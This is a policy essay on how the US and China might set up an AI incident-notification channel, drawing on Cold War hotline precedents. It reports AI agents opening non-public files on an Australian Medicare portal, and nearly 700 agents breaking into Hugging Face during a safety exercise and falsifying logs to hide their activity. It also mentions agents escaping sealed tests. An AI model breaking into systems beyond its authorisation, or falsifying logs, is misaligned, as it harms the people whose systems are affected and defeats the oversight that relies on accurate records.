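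Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on incidents that cause grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, she would want both leaders to be told quickly. The 1971 agreement also separated urgent messages from others.

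The choice of trigger matters because an agent that only opens files in another country would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Chan's higher threshold would produce fewer notices and less embarrassment. But the amount of damage is a poor guide to the risk of war, because an agent that entered a nuclear command network without damaging anything could frighten a government far more than one that shut down a hospital.

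Nobody quoted by VOA proposes a deadline in hours. A company could not meet a deadline counted from the incident itself if it did not yet know about the incident. Negotiators could instead count the deadline from when the company learns of the incident, and accept a short first notice with details to follow. But this would reward companies for not looking hard for incidents, so the rule would also need a minimum standard for monitoring AI agents.

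*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. The Cold War record supports this for the people who operate a channel, but routine messages gave presidents and ministers little practice.

### The case against expecting much

Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, doubts that the channel will be useful unless the text defines an incident and specifies "who sits at each end". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as one. Negotiators could answer with a list of examples, but each one would require a government to disclose something it might prefer to hide.

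Another objection is that the rivalry is too intense. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, but that dialogue could still help each government understand the risks. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. This is a weaker objection to incident notices, since the Cold War governments agreed on notices that limited no weapons.

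China's use of existing channels is a stronger reason for doubt. In August 2022, China suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023, the two countries agreed to restore it, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they have had little contact through it since. The American and Russian risk reduction centers, by contrast, kept exchanging messages after Russia invaded Ukraine.

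The United States and China have resumed military talks. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month. But the two militaries were making slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). If the two sides struggle to agree on rules for ships and aircraft, which both can see, rules for software will probably take longer.

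### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 an agent belonging to the American company OpenAI opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into an Australian government portal and other websites.

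Each step in the earlier causal chain can be compared with what happened.

| Step | In the Medicare case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The owner detects the event | OpenAI learned of it in August | 44 to 74 days |
| The owner decides to tell the victim | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | 10 to 40 days |
| The message arrives in time | It came too late to stop the agent from opening the files | – |
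| It reaches the people who decide | It reached the government; its path inside is unclear | Unknown |
| They believe it and act | Australia later disclosed the breach | Unknown |

The first failure was in detection, because whatever the exact date in August, more than half of the delay passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. Even if a treaty had required OpenAI to report the breach as soon as it knew, Australia would still have waited at least six weeks. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, American officers noticed the problem at once, but nobody told Moscow.

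OpenAI then took between ten days and about six weeks to notify Australia. It may have been checking what the agent had done or deciding how much to admit, and the dates alone do not show which. A deadline would have helped shorten this part of the delay.

This was a notice from a company to a foreign government. Under an agreement between states, OpenAI would have had to tell the US government, which would then have had to tell the Australian government, adding a step where the message could stall. The earlier illustrative chain removed about 7% of the risk. Adding a step that succeeded half the time would cut that to under 4%. A company can also notify a victim faster directly than through its government.

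But a company cannot speak for its country's intelligence services. If the files had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have wanted the American government to assure them that the intrusion was not spying. They might also have discovered it themselves during those 84 days. Australia is a close American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, so the case is a poor test of whether a notice can calm a rival, though it is a good test of speed.

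By contrast, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the victim knew before the agents' owner did. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke in during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Fortune*, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In such a case, the victim could start the exchange sooner by asking a question than the owner could by sending a notice.

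### Where the nuclear analogy holds

Many AI incidents would leave governments more time to respond than the nuclear false alarms did, which favors notification. In the false alarms, asking Moscow and getting an ordinary reply would have taken longer than the president had to decide. A government that finds an intruder in its networks usually has to trace the source before it can retaliate, which may take days or weeks. A message within a day or two could still influence its decision on whether to retaliate, even if the AI agent did all its damage in a few seconds. A message that slow would not help if an incident blinded a country's warning radars, since its leaders might have only minutes to decide.

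A government can report a private company's AI failure without admitting one of its own, which should make disclosure less painful than it was for Soviet or American commanders. It can also require companies in its jurisdiction to report incidents, though it cannot force a rival government to do so. But Triolo argues that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without these systems, a government can pass on only what companies choose to tell it.

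Washington may be slow to create such a system. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" super intelligence, though he added that "we have to watch it". A narrow duty to report would fit that position, but companies might resist it as a first step toward wider rules. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would go further than incident reports and could prevent some incidents, but they would be harder to agree on because they could slow each side's own companies.

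Some AI systems have no identifiable operator who could report an incident, whereas governments in 1971 could assume that every nuclear weapon had an owner who would know if it exploded. AI developers often publish models that anyone can download. If a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the developer and the Chinese government might not know about it.

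#### Proving that an intrusion was an accident

A long-range missile's track shows where it was launched, but an AI agent may work through rented servers in several countries, so the victim may not know who ran it or whether anyone told it to break in. Christopher LaRoche writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that an AI hotline could be "a step in the right direction", but warns that it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

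An explanation is more convincing if it comes before the victim discovers the intrusion. Suppose half of all intrusions by American agents into Chinese government networks are accidents and half are spying. Chinese investigators find one and ask Washington about it. If Washington would claim an accident in 90% of accidents and 60% of spying cases, that claim would lower the chance that the intrusion was spying only from 50% to 40%.

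Spies rarely report an intrusion that nobody has noticed. Suppose Washington would report half of its undiscovered accidents but only 2% of its undiscovered spying operations. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a notice would lower the chance of spying to about 4%. Better monitoring of AI agents would therefore make notices more credible as well as faster, because more of them would arrive before the victim had reason to be suspicious.

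A notice sent after a discovery needs details that the victim can check if it is to be persuasive, such as which servers the agent used, when it was active and which files it opened. A company could share most of these without revealing how it built its model. Explaining how the agent got in is riskier. The victim needs to know this to repair its system, but the same flaw may exist in many other systems, including American ones, and the victim's government could exploit it. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

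The theft of a model would be even harder to report. A rival would learn from the notice that someone had defeated the company's security and that a copy of the model was outside the company's control. The rival might well try to get that copy.

#### Too few incidents or too many

Nuclear weapons accidents were too rare for governments to learn much from reporting them, but AI incidents may be far more common. The Medicare and Hugging Face cases began less than four weeks apart and involved agents from the same company. If such incidents continue, officials could develop standard forms, compare cases and complain about late notices, much as the two navies did with dangerous maneuvers.

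Frequent use of a channel does not guarantee that governments will report incidents through it, however. Few cyber messages passed through the American risk reduction center, although it had the equipment, the staff and years of practice, so the obstacle was probably the governments' willingness to report. Those messages are a closer precedent for AI notices than missile launch notices are, because cyber incidents, like AI incidents, are hard to trace.

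If the threshold were very low, and companies reported every time an AI agent opened a page without permission, the few alarming cases could instead get lost among routine ones. Staff receiving the reports might also get used to reassuring reports and mistake a serious warning for another harmless error.

### Which duties governments would probably use

The table lists duties that an AI agreement might contain and what to expect of each, based on the Cold War record. The expectations are judgments, and the first three assume that the two countries are still talking to each other.

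| Possible duty | Expected use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test the line and hold scheduled meetings | Regular | They follow a timetable and reveal almost nothing |
| Answer questions about an intrusion | Some use, with many late or vague answers | The victim has a strong reason to ask |
| Report an incident that the other side is about to discover | Occasional | Silence would hide little |
| Report an intrusion that nobody abroad has noticed | Rare | The sender could probably keep it secret |
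| Report a stolen model or a failure inside a laboratory | Almost never | The notice would expose secrets or weaknesses |
| Report a failure in a military AI system | Almost never | Armed forces would have to disclose it to a rival |

A duty to answer questions could be especially useful. Soviet officials themselves brought up the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and the secret protocol of 1976 required an urgent answer to certain requests. An AI agreement could require a reply within a set time, such as 24 hours, even if officials could only say that they were still investigating. A spy agency could abuse such a rule to learn what the other side had detected, so the country asking might first have to give the time and place of the intrusion it was asking about.

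The best Cold War precedent for a voluntary report is Gorbachev's message about the fire aboard K-219, which the American navy was bound to notice. Governments will probably also report AI incidents that a company is about to announce or that journalists already know about. Such a report may still help by giving the other government a few hours to prepare, but it will be weak evidence that officials would report an incident they could hide.

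The closest AI equivalent to a launch notice might be advance notice of large tests in which agents can use the open internet. Companies plan these tests, so they could say beforehand when the agents would run and which servers they would use. A network operator who saw strange traffic from those servers would have an innocent explanation for it. But a spy could use an announced test as cover, and the notices would not cover agents that escaped from a test their developers believed was sealed. Companies would also worry about revealing their plans to competitors.

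### What records would let outsiders judge

Frequent incidents would make an AI agreement easier to evaluate than the nuclear ones, which outsiders could hardly judge even after decades of peace. For each serious cross-border incident that becomes public, the two governments could publish five dates:

- when the incident began;
- when the company learned of it;
- when the company told its own government;
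- when that government told the other one;
- when the other government replied.

These dates would show where the delay arose while revealing little about the technology. In the Medicare case, outsiders can already tell from three dates that detection took longer than disclosure. The governments could also publish yearly totals for notices, questions and answers, as the American risk reduction center has done for its traffic. They would need to count real incidents separately from tests and follow-up messages, because heavy traffic could otherwise hide the fact that no accidents had been reported.

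Outsiders would also need to know about incidents that produced no notice. Company disclosures, independent investigations and reports from victims could reveal some, and a domestic reporting system could reveal more. Intelligence agencies will keep other cases secret, so the count will always be incomplete.

Even a short list would be informative. Suppose, as before, that a working agreement produces a notice after half of the qualifying incidents and a purely political one after 5%. Two notices from four incidents would then be about 28 times as likely under the working agreement as under the political one. This calculation assumes that the incidents are independent, and it should exclude notices of events that were already public. At the pace of the summer of 2026, four qualifying incidents might occur within two or three years if enough incidents affected China or the United States.

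The governments would first have to publish a definition of an incident and name the offices that would send and receive reports. Without the definition, nobody could tell whether a failure to report broke the agreement. The governments could also publish the dates of successful tests of the communication line. These dates would show whether the line stayed open during a dispute over Taiwan or advanced chips, without revealing anything about AI.
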